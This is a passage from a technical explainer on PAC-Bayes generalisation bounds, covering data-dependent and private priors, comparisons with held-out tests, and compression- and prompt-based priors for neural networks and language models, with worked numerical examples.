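The first term, I(W;S) = E_S[KL(Q(S)‖P*)], is the mutual information between the policy and the sample. It measures how much the policy depends on the sample, so it is zero for a learner that ignores the data. The choice of P does not affect it. The second term measures how far the prior P is from P*, and it is zero only if the two are equal.

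Suppose half of all samples lead a learner to one posterior over the policies A, B and C, and the other half lead it to another:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior after half of the samples | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Posterior after the other half | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Oracle prior P* | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Engineer's prior P | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The engineer's prior has a KL divergence of 1.375 from the first posterior and 0.605 from the second, or 0.990 on average. Mutual information accounts for 0.310 of this average and misfit for 0.680. A better prior could therefore reduce this average by at most 0.680.

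For a fixed learner, the linear bound averages to

E_S[r(Q(S))] + λ/(8n) + ( I(W;S) + KL(P*‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / λ

and P appears only in the misfit. Langford and Blum worked with learners that make no errors on the sample, for which the bound is linear in the KL divergence. Dziugaite and colleagues show that the result holds for linear bounds in general. With the square-root bound, P* minimises only an upper limit on the average margin, because the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average. *Convergence of Statistical Estimators via Mutual Information Bounds* (2024) also arrives at mutual information by optimising the prior, starting from a PAC-Bayes bound that holds on average over samples.

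No prior helps some learners, such as the one that memorises the safe side of each field in its sample. Even an engineer who knew the safe side of every possible field could not predict which 1,000 of them the learner would see. If there are far more than a million possible fields, the oracle prior still gives a KL divergence of about 693, the same as the coin-tossing prior.

### What misfit costs for Gaussian priors

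An average of many Gaussians is usually not a Gaussian, so for neural networks researchers look for the best prior among the Gaussians only. Let the posterior have its centre at the trained weights w_S and the prior at w₀, both with standard deviation σ for every weight. The KL divergence is then ‖w_S − w₀‖²/(2σ²). If w̄ is the average of w_S over samples,

E_S[ ‖w_S − w₀‖² ] / (2σ²) = E_S[ ‖w_S − w̄‖² ] / (2σ²) + ‖w̄ − w₀‖² / (2σ²)

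This has the same structure as the general identity. The first term on the right measures how much the learner's output varies from sample to sample, which no choice of centre can reduce. The second is the squared distance between the centre and the mean w̄, divided by twice the variance. It is zero when the centre is w̄, so w̄ is the best choice.

For a network with 1,000 weights and σ = 0.1, the KL divergence is 125 if the two centres differ by 0.05 in every weight. With 1,000 fields, the margin is then 25.7 percentage points. Halving the distance between the centres reduces the divergence to 31 and the margin to 13.9 points.

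Widening the prior is a poor substitute for placing it well. If the engineer doubles the prior's standard deviation to 0.2 and leaves the posterior's at 0.1, the distance term falls from 125 to 31, but the mismatch between the two spreads adds a second term of 318. Widening the posterior to match would remove this second term, but it would also add more noise to the weights, which tends to raise the error rate.

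Equal standard deviations also give all weights equal importance. *PAC-Bayes Information Bottleneck* (2021) instead weights the squared distance by the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a network's predictions are to each weight. Moving a weight that hardly affects the predictions then adds little to this distance.

### Setting data aside

Nobody can compute w̄ without knowing the distribution of cases, but part of the data can provide an estimate of it. The usual procedure has four steps:

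1. Set aside m of the n cases without looking at the others.
2. Train a network on these m cases and centre the prior on its weights.
3. Train the posterior on all n cases.
4. Compute the empirical risk on the remaining n − m cases only, and put n − m in place of n in the bound.

Writing S₁ for the cases set aside and S₂ for the rest, the certificate becomes

R(Q) ≤ r₂(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P(S₁)) + ln(2√(n−m)/δ)) / (2(n−m)) )

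where r₂ is the empirical risk on S₂. The bound is valid because the prior does not depend on S₂. The same reasoning permits a prior trained on human demonstrations. Unlike an ordinary test set, S₂ can also help to train the final policy.

Flynn, Reeb and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems*, believe that Matthias Seeger was the first to learn the prior from part of the data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, credit the technique to Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, who noticed in 2007 that giving up data to learn the prior does not always help.

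For the network with a KL divergence of 125, giving 500 of the 1,000 fields to the prior improves the margin only if the KL divergence falls below 59, less than half its former value. For the three policies A, B and C, splitting cannot help, because the margin was already 6.5 points with a divergence of 1.375, and 500 fields give a margin of 8.2 points even with a divergence of zero.

### When part of the data beats the oracle

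Dziugaite and colleagues prove that splitting the sample to learn a prior from part of the data can help even an engineer who knows the distribution and can compute P*.

They compare P* with a second oracle prior, E[Q(S) | S₁], which averages the learner's posterior over all samples that share the part S₁. By the same argument as before, its expected KL divergence is the conditional mutual information I(W;S|S₁), which is what the learner takes from the rest of the sample once S₁ is known. Their linear bound has a free parameter, and with this parameter at one half the bound is R(Q) ≤ 2r(Q) + 2(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n. The prior that uses S₁ then gives a bound at least as good on average exactly when

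I(W;S)/n − I(W;S|S₁)/(n−m) ≥ B + ln(1/δ)·m / (n(n−m))

The left side is the reduction in information per certifying case. B is the expected difference between the posterior's empirical risk on S₂ and on the whole sample, and it is zero if the engineer picks S₁ at random. The last term is the penalty for certifying with fewer cases. With 1,000 fields, half of them set aside at random, and δ = 0.05, a learner with a mutual information of 100 needs a conditional mutual information of at most 48.5.

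Because I(W;S) is the sum of I(W;S₁) and I(W;S|S₁), the left side is positive only if the cases in S₁ carry more information per case about the final policy than the others. This never happens with a learner that ignores the order of its cases. When cases are independent, knowing some of them never makes another less informative about the policy, so the first half of the sample carries at most half of the information. For such a learner, splitting can still improve on a badly placed prior by reducing its misfit, but it cannot improve on P*.

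Networks trained by stochastic gradient descent depend on the order of the training cases, because the method adjusts the weights after each small batch, usually in smaller and smaller steps. Dziugaite and colleagues give a simple model of this, based on an example by Nagarajan and Kolter. A linear classifier is trained on 100 cases, each with a few useful inputs and many inputs of pure noise. Training passes through the data once, adding the first case to the weights in full, the second at half strength, and the hundredth at one hundredth. The weights on the useful inputs come out the same for every sample, but the weights on the noise inputs differ, and the first case contributes 61% of their variance.

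The bound is vacuous even for P* when the prior uses no data, but it falls to about 0.15 when the prior uses the first 24 cases. Those cases account for 98% of the variance in the noise weights, so someone who knows them can predict most of the random part of the final weights. The dimensions and noise levels were chosen to produce this effect, so the example proves that data in the prior can be essential, but not that it usually is.

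### From 11% to 1.4% on handwritten digits

For real networks, Dziugaite and colleagues had to approximate the oracle prior. They trained the network for one pass over the set-aside images, then started two runs from the resulting weights. One run trained on all the data until the training error fell to a chosen level, and its final weights became the centre of the posterior. The other trained only on the set-aside images and supplied the centre of the prior. The runs share a starting point because independent runs can end at very different weights, even on the same data.

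They also tested how much more knowledge of the distribution could improve a prior. They gave the second run fresh images to replace the ones it was missing, which makes the weights it ended with an unbiased estimate of the ideal centre. Once the set-aside share reached 40%, the prior trained without fresh images was as close to the final weights as the one trained with them. Most of the unpredictability in training therefore comes from its early part.

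The best bound on the MNIST digits was about 11%, compared with 46% for the best previously published bound. For all three networks tested, the bound was tightest when the prior was learned from part of the data. Training to a lower error loosened the bound, apparently because the extra steps moved the weights in ways the prior could not predict.

A further experiment trained the posterior by minimising the bound itself. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, a 20-layer network had an error of about 20% and a bound of about 23%. Ordinary training of the same network, without the usual image augmentation, gave an error of about 16%.

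Later work improved considerably on these results, which were strong for 2020. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues published much tighter bounds in 2021. In *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes*, Clerico, Deligiannidis and Doucet (2022) beat the 2021 training method in every experiment by optimising the actual error rate instead of a smooth substitute. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) combined data in the prior with a method for compressing networks. The table shows their bounds with and without data in the prior, alongside the earlier ones. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of clothing images in the same format as the digits.

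| Error bound | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, Dziugaite, data in the prior | 11% | 38% | 23% |
| 2021, Pérez-Ortiz, data in the prior | 1.5% | – | 16.7% |
| 2022, Lotfi, data in the prior | 1.4% | 10.1% | 16.6% |
| 2022, Lotfi, no data in the prior | 11.6% | 32.8% | 58.2% |

With data in the prior, Lotfi and colleagues also reached 40.9% on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs with a thousand classes.

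### Making the set-aside data count

Splitting the data wastes some of what the engineer knows, because a prior trained on ten cases enters the bound in the same way as one trained on ten thousand. Only the size of S₂ determines the confidence. Wu and colleagues point out that this also defeats the purpose of updating a prior in several rounds, since the final bound depends only on the last batch of data.

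Mhammedi, Grünwald and Guedj found a partial remedy in 2019. They train a reference policy h on S₁, split R(Q) into R(Q) − R(h) and R(h), and bound each part separately. If Q and h mostly make mistakes on the same cases, the difference varies little and a small sample is enough to bound it tightly. The bound on R(h) needs no KL term, since h doesn't depend on S₂. But both bounds are still computed from S₂ alone.

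Wu and colleagues compare the posterior with the prior itself, scaled down by a factor γ:

R(Q) = [ R(Q) − γ·R(P) ] + γ·R(P)

The engineer trains P and chooses γ using only S₁, so P is a valid prior for bounding the difference on S₂. But P is also a posterior relative to a prior P₀ chosen without any data. Because a PAC-Bayes bound allows the posterior to depend on the sample, the engineer can bound R(P) with all n cases, including those in S₁ that trained P. This bound includes a KL(P‖P₀) term.

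This step can be repeated. With three rounds and γ = ½ in each, the margin on the first round's policies has a weight of only a quarter in the final certificate. The difference between the losses takes several values, such as −½, 0, ½ and 1, and standard bounds for yes-or-no losses don't exploit its small variance. Wu and colleagues therefore derive a new inequality that splits a quantity with several values into a sum of yes-or-no quantities and bounds each one. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* applies it by pairing every case with a policy drawn from the previous round's distribution. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the recursive procedure clearly outperformed earlier methods.

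An engineer can also use the two halves of the data symmetrically, so that every case serves once for construction and once for certification. *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) describes a 2021 certificate of this kind for majority votes, in which many simple classifiers vote on each answer. Each half supplies the classifiers and the prior for one vote, which the engineer certifies on the other half. A weighted combination of the two votes then has a combined guarantee. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) extends this cross-bounding to guarantees for a single vote drawn from the posterior.

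### Private priors

A prior can even depend on the whole certification sample if no single case influences it much. Dziugaite and Roy (2018) formalise this condition in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy*. A randomised procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing any one case changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. A prior chosen by such a procedure mostly reflects the distribution of cases rather than chance features of the sample.

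The bound then needs a correction. In square-root form it is

R(Q) − r(Q) ≤ √( ½·[ (KL(Q‖P(S)) + ln(4√n/δ))/n + ε²/2 + ε·√(ln(4/δ)/(2n)) ] )

With 1,000 fields and δ = 0.05, the two terms in ε add as much to the bound as an extra KL divergence of 9.7 if ε = 0.1, and 547 if ε = 1. A small ε keeps this correction small but lets the prior depend only slightly on the data.

A single policy drawn from the Gibbs posterior is private with ε = 2λ/n, and it can serve as the centre of a Gaussian prior. With 1,000 fields, ε = 0.1 allows λ = 50. For a fixed λ the correction shrinks as the sample grows, so the method suits large samples best. Exact draws from the Gibbs posterior are infeasible for networks, but Dziugaite and Roy prove that a centre close enough to a private one is sufficient, which makes it possible to use gradient descent with added noise. Their bounds were sometimes non-vacuous where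 other bounds of this type were vacuous.

Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor proposed the main alternative that uses all the data for certification. Their prior is a Gibbs distribution with the true risk in place of the empirical risk. Nobody can compute this prior, but its KL divergence from the ordinary Gibbs posterior is at most about λ·√(2·ln(2√n/δ)/n) + λ²/(2n), whatever the distribution of cases. For 1,000 fields, this bound is 17 at λ = 100 and 620 at λ = 1,000.

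Dziugaite and Roy object that this generality makes the bound loose. At a high λ, networks drawn from the Gibbs posterior fit random labels and fail on new cases, so a bound that is the same for every distribution must be large enough to cover that failure. On real labels, the networks do not overfit at the same λ, but the bound is no smaller.

### A comparison on decision tasks

Flynn and colleagues compared these ways of choosing a prior on bandit problems, in which a system chooses among several actions and sees the reward only for the action it chose. The learner works from a log of past choices and estimates a new policy's reward by giving more weight to logged actions that the new policy would choose more often. The bounds are guaranteed minimum rewards, so higher is better.

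No elaborate prior beat the uniform prior on the simplest task, which had ten actions, no other information, and a log of 1,000 choices. With a uniform prior over ten actions, the KL divergence is at most ln 10, about 2.3, so a better prior can lower it by very little.

In the second task, ten numbers described each situation, the policies were linear functions of these numbers, and the log held 10,000 choices. A prior learned from part of the log gave both a higher reward and a higher guarantee than a standard Gaussian. The private prior barely helped, because the correction cancelled the benefit once ε was large enough to make the prior informative. The best ε was therefore close to zero, which gave nearly the same result as the uninformed prior. The method of Lever and colleagues had a similar problem, since its guarantee was best at a value of λ too small to fit the data.

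Flynn and colleagues then trained neural-network policies, using half of the log to learn the prior and the other half to compute the guarantee. On a task made from handwritten digits, the learned policy had an expected reward of 0.94 and a guarantee of 0.91. The experiments covered a limited set of tasks, but the ranking agrees with the formulas, in which splitting the data divides the sample size by a fixed factor, while the correction for privacy grows as the prior learns more.

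### Is a held-out test enough?

An engineer who has trained a good network on S₁ could simply test it on S₂ and apply Hoeffding's inequality or a tighter relative. No posterior is necessary. Picard-Weibel and colleagues made this comparison for fourteen published results with data in the prior, all from two papers by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. They tested the network at the centre of each prior on the cases that the PAC-Bayes bound had used, with the same confidence of 96.5%. The plain test gave the smaller bound in thirteen cases, by between 0.2 and 4.6 percentage points. Four of the fourteen are:

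| Task | Certifying cases | PAC-Bayes bound | Test bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase (spam e-mails) | 1,840 | 14.0% | 9.4% |
| Electricity | 18,124 | 22.3% | 22.9% |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 30,000 | 1.55% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 70% of data in the prior | 18,000 | 16.7% | 15.6% |

One bound covers networks drawn from the posterior, and the other covers the single network at the prior's centre. The comparison is still fair if the engineer only wants a policy with a good guarantee, and the extra training on S₂ did not produce a better one.

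A held-out test can be treated as the special case in which the posterior equals the prior. Moving the posterior away from the prior improves the bound only if it lowers the empirical risk by more than it adds to the margin. A small bound requires a prior that already gives enough probability to good policies, which leaves little to gain by moving. With a narrow prior, even a small move adds a lot to the margin, so the posterior stays close to the prior.

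This may also explain why the KL divergence did not grow with the size of the network in the experiments of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. Picard-Weibel and colleagues suggest that larger networks learn better priors from S₁. The posterior then has less to improve, and training stops moving it sooner, which keeps the divergence small. The theory doesn't explain why larger networks learn better priors.

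Lotfi and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their experiments. When their method set how much to learn at each stage, nearly all of the learning happened in training the prior, and the KL divergence fell almost to zero. The bound was then essentially Hoeffding's inequality on the held-out data. A Hoeffding bound on a prior trained with a small fraction of the data matched or beat earlier data-dependent PAC-Bayes bounds.

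The bandit experiments are more favourable to PAC-Bayes. Flynn and colleagues compared their neural-network policies with those from two methods certified by a held-out test. Their own guarantees were higher in almost every case and never clearly worse. However, the other methods also trained their policies differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the bound.

Dziugaite and colleagues anticipated the objection. They agree that someone who wants only the tightest bound should train on most of the data and keep a small part for a test. But they wanted to understand why gradient descent generalises, and a test is useless for that because it certifies that a network works without explaining why. They argue that if the reason lies in the distribution of cases, a bound has to capture the relevant properties of that distribution, and using extra data to estimate them is legitimate.

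This reply holds for part of their work. In their main experiments, the posterior came from ordinary training, which did not penalize distance from the prior. The KL divergence therefore measured how far the remaining data moved the weights. It showed that the early data largely determine where training ends, which a held-out test could not have revealed.

But the reply does not cover what is learned while building the prior. Lotfi and colleagues argue that when the prior is built from data, the bound constrains only the step from prior to posterior. If the network has already learned to recognise digits from S₁, the bound does not explain why that learning carried over to new images. They conclude that priors built without the task's data are more informative about generalisation, even though their own bounds are much looser without those data.

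## Short descriptions and pretrained models as priors

A prior based on description length gives more probability to policies with shorter descriptions. It needs no data from the task, so the engineer can keep every case for certification. It yields useful bounds even for language models with billions of weights, provided the description covers only what training changed.

### From bits to probabilities

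Suppose each policy has its own file, a string of zeros and ones from which a fixed program can rebuild the policy, and no file is the beginning of another. If we toss a coin repeatedly and write down the results, the chance that they start with a particular file of C bits is 2 to the power −C. The results can start with at most one file, so these chances add up to at most one and can serve as a prior:

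P(π) = 2^(−C(π)), so ln(1/P(π)) = C(π)·ln 2 ≈ 0.693·C(π)

Each extra bit in a policy's description halves its prior probability and adds 0.693 to the penalty. For a description of C bits and a sample of n cases, the margin in the bound for listed policies is roughly √(C·ln 2 / 2n). Reducing the margin to 10 percentage points takes about 35 cases per bit, and the bound is vacuous above 2.9 bits per case.

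An ordinary compressed file doesn't mark its own end, so it could be the beginning of another file. Writing the file's length in front fixes this and adds about 2·ln C to the penalty, where C is the length in bits. For a file of 8,000 bits, this is equivalent to about 26 extra bits.

The ideal version of this prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, uses the length of the shortest program that produces the policy. No general method can compute that length, but any file that reproduces the policy gives an upper limit on it. A bound computed from such a file's length is therefore valid, and better compression could only tighten it.

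For their bounds with a prior that uses no data, Lotfi and colleagues trained networks that could be stored in short files. The weights are θ = θ₀ + M·w, where a fixed random seed determines the starting weights θ₀ and the matrix M. Training adjusts only the short list w. The method then rounds the numbers in w to a few values and uses shorter codes for the more common ones. For the MNIST digits, the best file was 0.38 kilobytes, or about 3,000 bits, compared with 6.23 kilobytes in earlier work.

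### The choice of description language

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) uses a puzzle to show how much depends on the language of the descriptions. An unknown function f maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range, and arithmetic wraps around after 18. We observe that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Both f(x) = x and f(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 fit these observations, but the first predicts f(0) = 0 and the second predicts f(0) = 9.

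In a language for straight lines, a description lists two coefficients, and the function x takes log₂(19²) ≈ 8.5 bits. In a language with four coefficients, the cubic takes 17 bits. But in a language with x³ − 4x² built in, a description lists only the two remaining coefficients, so the cubic takes 8.5 bits and the function x has no description. Each of the two-coefficient languages covers 361 functions, and the formula gives the same margin for both.

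Every prior favors policies with short descriptions in some language. For any prior P, there is a code that describes each policy π in log₂(1/P(π)) bits, rounded up. Calling a policy "simple" therefore gives no information about its prior probability unless we specify the language.

General-purpose programming languages limit this freedom somewhat, because a program in one language will run in another if an interpreter comes with it. File lengths then differ by at most the length of the interpreter. But a 10,000-bit interpreter alone would make the margin 8.3 points with 500,000 cases and 186 points with 1,000 cases, so the choice of language can decide whether a bound is useful at realistic sample sizes.

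As with any prior, the engineer has to choose the description language before seeing the certification sample. Otherwise, they could pick a language that describes the trained policy in one bit, and the resulting bound would be invalid.

### Describing only the change

A pretrained model can be part of the language. The decoding program then starts with the model's weights, and each file describes only how to change them. Policies close to the pretrained model have short files and high prior probability.

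Lotfi and colleagues did this by replacing the random starting weights θ₀ with weights trained on a different image collection. The table shows their bounds on the error rate. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes.

| Task | Pretraining data | Bound from random weights | Bound from pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SVHN | 11.6% | 9.0% |
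| Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 32.8% | 28.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 58.2% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | 94.6% | 81.3% |

Pretraining helped in all four cases, but it could also make the bound worse. If the new task has little in common with the old one, the good policies may be far from the pretrained weights and need longer files than they would without pretraining.

### A language model trained on checkable tasks

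*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) is the most ambitious use of this idea so far. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions. The model writes answers, the program gives each one a score of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes correct answers more likely. The average reward is therefore the model's accuracy.

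A language model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) in its answer at random, with probabilities that depend on its weights. Two policies therefore have different distributions over answers, which complicates any bound that has to hold for all policies at once. Zhu and colleagues move the randomness outside the policy. They add an independent random number from a fixed Gumbel distribution to the model's score for each possible token, then pick the token with the highest total.

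This procedure leaves the probabilities unchanged. If two tokens have probabilities of 70% and 30%, their scores can be ln 0.7 = −0.36 and ln 0.3 = −1.20. The second token is chosen if its noise exceeds the first token's noise by more than 0.85, which happens 30% of the time. Given the prompt and the noise, each policy's answer is fixed. The noise has the same distribution for every policy, so it can be part of the test case.

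**The theorem.** Take n independent prompts and k answers to each, and write a(π) for a policy's accuracy on them and A(π) for its accuracy over the whole distribution of prompts. Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy satisfies

A(π) ≥ a(π) − (1 + 1/√k)·√( (C·ln 2 + 2·ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality twice, each time dividing half of the failure probability among the policies in proportion to their prior probabilities. The first application covers the choice of prompts and gives the 1 in the first bracket. The second covers the noise and gives the 1/√k. Generating more answers shrinks only the 1/√k term, because answers to the same prompt are not independent cases.

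Zhu and colleagues generated 64 answers per prompt, which makes the noise penalty one eighth of the prompt penalty. Answering every prompt 64 times would have taken a lot of compute, so they estimated a(π) from 4,096 randomly chosen training prompts. Estimating from a sample adds another 2.2 points to the margin at δ = 0.05.

**The pipeline.** The base model, Qwen3.5-4B, has about four billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, a file containing all of them would give a margin of about 22,000 points in mathematics. A common way to describe only the change is LoRA, which adds to each weight matrix the product of two thin matrices. Even the thinnest version exceeds the size limit by a factor of more than 500, according to *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, a blog post by Zhu, Alur and Kang. They reached the required size in three steps:

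1. They trained a teacher by reinforcement learning, using LoRA with no tight limit on size.
2. They trained a student to imitate the teacher. The student wrote its own answers, and the teacher's probabilities provided a correction at every token. The student could adjust only 16 numbers for each of 249 weight matrices, 3,984 in total. The pretrained weights and a fixed random seed determined how these numbers changed the matrices.
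3. They rounded each of the 3,984 numbers to one of five values and compressed the result.

The teacher's size does not enter the bound, because the bound depends only on the final policy's file and its accuracy. In mathematics, the compressed numbers took 7,642 bits. Listing the five values took another 80 bits, and recording that there were five took 4. The total of 7,726 bits is less than a kilobyte, or about 160 words of plain text.

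The table gives the four domains with the file sizes the paper lists. The last two columns follow from the formula, with δ = 0.05 and the correction for using 4,096 prompts.

| Domain | Training prompts | File size, in bits | Prompt penalty, in points | Total margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 7.7 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 4.9 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 5.4 | 8.3 |
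| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 3.3 | 6.0 |

The formula also shows how large a file a given penalty allows. Zhu and colleagues report a prompt penalty of 7–8 points in mathematics. Setting the penalty equal to t and solving for C gives

C·ln 2 + 2·ln C + ln(3/δ) = 2n·t²

For n = 456,285 and t = 0.07, the right side is 4,472 and C is about 6,400 bits. For t = 0.08, C is about 8,400 bits. The actual file size is between these two values. The paper gives the same range of 7–8 points for programming and general knowledge, but the file sizes it lists imply only about 5.

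The guaranteed accuracies were 9 to 51 points above the base model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the compressed student's. The students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. In mathematics, programming and general knowledge, distillation and rounding took away 6 to 11 points, about as many as the limited number of prompts did.

Zhu and colleagues also removed parts of the pipeline to see which ones mattered. Training the small update directly by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 15% on average, because a single reward per answer provides too little information to train such a small update. Replacing the 3,984 numbers with the thinnest LoRA made the bound vacuous at every level of rounding. With a base model half the size, LoRA gave a bound slightly above random guessing but below that model's accuracy before training. Rounding to two values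 ruined accuracy, and using many values lengthened the file faster than it improved accuracy.

Here too, a held-out test gives a better guarantee than such bounds, which Zhu and colleagues hope companies will use to verify specialised models before deployment. Holding out 4,096 mathematics prompts, less than 1% of the data, would give a margin of 1.9 points by Hoeffding's inequality. The same test would also work for the more accurate teacher, without compression. The compression bound is more interesting as an explanation than as a guarantee. A file of under a kilobyte cannot hold the answers to many of the 456,285 problems, so most of the student's improvement must come from something more general than memorised answers.

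This explanation assumes that the base model had not already learned from those problems. Much of the material was public before Qwen3.5's release in February 2026. If pretraining included it, the prior depends on the certification sample and the theorem does not apply. The paper lists two limitations, changed conditions at deployment and the model's small size, but neither covers this possibility.

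### Prompts as policies

A prompt can also turn a pretrained model into a policy without changing any weights. The prompt is then the whole description of the policy, and the probability a language model assigns to the prompt can serve as the prior. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach for image classifiers built on CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. The classifier has one prompt per class and chooses the class whose prompt best matches the image.

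They used the language model LLaMA-7B as the prior. Their posterior puts all its weight on the chosen prompts, so the KL divergence is the sum of −ln p over all the prompts' tokens, where p is the prior probability of each token given the ones before it. Some prompts were handwritten, and others came from a greedy search that added whichever token reduced the training error most.

| Task | Training error | Test error | Bound, uniform prior | Bound, language-model prior |
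|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, searched prompts | 2.3% | 2.8% | 12.8% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-100, searched prompts | 14.2% | 18.0% | 47.1% | 26.6% |
| ImageNet, handwritten prompts | 24.3% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 31.9% |

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so these margins correspond to about 155 bits per class under the uniform prior and 21 bits under the language model. Under the uniform prior, ordinary English is no more likely than a random string of tokens.

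The bound of 31.9% is far below the 93.5% that Lotfi and colleagues obtained for ImageNet without data in the prior. But they had to describe a whole network, while Akinwande and colleagues took CLIP as given. They acknowledge that their bound cannot explain why CLIP's features suit so many images. They also assume that CLIP's training data did not include the images used for certification, which they could not check because the data are not public.

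If every token takes the same number of bits, the sample size needed grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove upper and lower bounds of this kind without using a language model as a prior. A language-model prior encodes predictable text in fewer bits per token, so it can reduce the sample size needed, but only if a good prompt for the task is predictable. Yu and colleagues also prove that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. A good prompt can therefore be hard to find even if it has high prior probability.

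Akinwande and colleagues' bound for CIFAR-10 rose to 63.4% with only 20 images per class. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) tried to improve such bounds by conditioning the language model on a description of the expected kind of prompt. Their task was to detect hate speech with 150 to 300 labelled comments. Their informative prior is the probability that Gemini 2.0 Flash assigns to a prompt, given a short note that a request for hate-speech labels will follow.

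| Prompt search | What the language model read first | −ln P of the prompt found | Bound on error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise the bound | Nothing | 44.5 | 88.2% | 14.9% |
| Minimise the bound | Short note on the task | 17.4 | 46.8% | 11.2% |
| Minimise the bound | Long text fitted to earlier prompts | 28.9 | 69.5% | 10.4% |
| Maximise accuracy | Short note on the task | 83.3 | 163% | 14.1% |

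With the short note, the search selected the prompt "Is this hate speech?" Searching for accuracy alone produced a longer prompt that listed race, religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation. The longer prompt had the lowest training error, 8.7%, but a higher test error than the short question.

The test errors have overlapping confidence intervals, so they give only weak evidence that improbable prompts overfit. The bounds also come from different numbers of comments. With equal sample sizes, the bounds in the first two rows become 73.4% and 46.8%, which still favours the informative prior. But an error bound of 46.8% at 90% confidence is barely below the 50% expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question. The prior in the third row comes from prompts that an earlier search found. Madras and colleagues do not say whether that search used separate comments, as a valid bound would require.

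A better prior over prompts cannot help if no prompt makes the model do the task well. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) therefore uses PAC-Bayes bounds to separate the error due to limited data from the error that more data cannot remove, which is due to misalignment or the model's limited abilities.

### The argument for universal induction

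A short file helps certify a policy that has done well on the sample, but it does not explain why any policy with a short file should do well. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that only universal induction, which considers all computer programs and favours short ones, can explain this.

Their argument starts from the No Free Lunch theorems. In the puzzle about f(0), 19¹⁶ functions agree with the three observations, and 19¹⁵ of them give each possible value of f(0). If all functions are equally likely in advance, every value of f(0) remains equally likely after the observations. Solving earlier problems doesn't help either if every sequence of problems is equally likely, because the next one is still equally likely to be any problem.

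Evolution, like any other form of learning, has to begin with a bias that does not come from the data. Suppose each creature computes some function and survives a test only if its answer is correct. If the first population contains all functions equally often, the survivors of three tests do no better than chance on the fourth.

The paper proposes a bias towards predictors that are easy to reach from the information one already has (one's "information vantage point"). For a program with internet access, this includes every library and pretrained model that a short command can download. The universal predictor averages the predictions of all programs that can use this information, giving a program of C bits a weight of 2 to the power −C.

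Suppose one of these programs is C bits long and assigns probability ν to the observed data. The universal predictor's average over programs is then at least 2^(−C)·ν, so its total logarithmic loss exceeds that program's by at most C bits, however long the sequence is. For a 7,726-bit program and 456,285 questions, this is at most 0.017 bits per question. The argument does not require the cases to be independent.

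Theorem 3 in the paper sharpens this result. Up to a constant, a rival can beat the universal predictor by at most the amount of information about the data that the rival's code contains and the vantage point lacks. Another theorem shows that no short program can reliably create such information.

This suggests how to choose a language. The engineer should use one in which everything already available has a short name, which for Zhu and colleagues includes the weights of Qwen3.5-4B. But the guarantee is only relative. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that the universal predictor may predict badly and claim only that no realistic alternative would do much better. The predictor can't be computed, and Ebtekar and colleagues describe the evidence that neural networks approximate it as preliminary.

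The bound is valid whether or not the world favours short programs, so certifying a policy does not require universal induction. If all functions were equally likely, the engineer would almost certainly find no short file that fitted a large sample, and the bound would be large. Universal induction concerns why the search for a short file succeeds, which is a question that comes before certification.

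Micah Goldblum and colleagues answered that question empirically in 2024. They found that real data sets and neural networks share a preference for low complexity. Ebtekar and colleagues reply, "low complexity relative to what, and why?" They add that past success cannot justify the preference, because the No Free Lunch argument applies to past problems too. This is a strong reply to anyone trying to justify learning without any assumptions. But an explanation of why a particular model generalises can rely on known regularities in the world, as other empirical explanations do, so "requires" in the title of Ebtekar and colleagues' paper is too strong for that purpose.

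### Whether real targets have short descriptions

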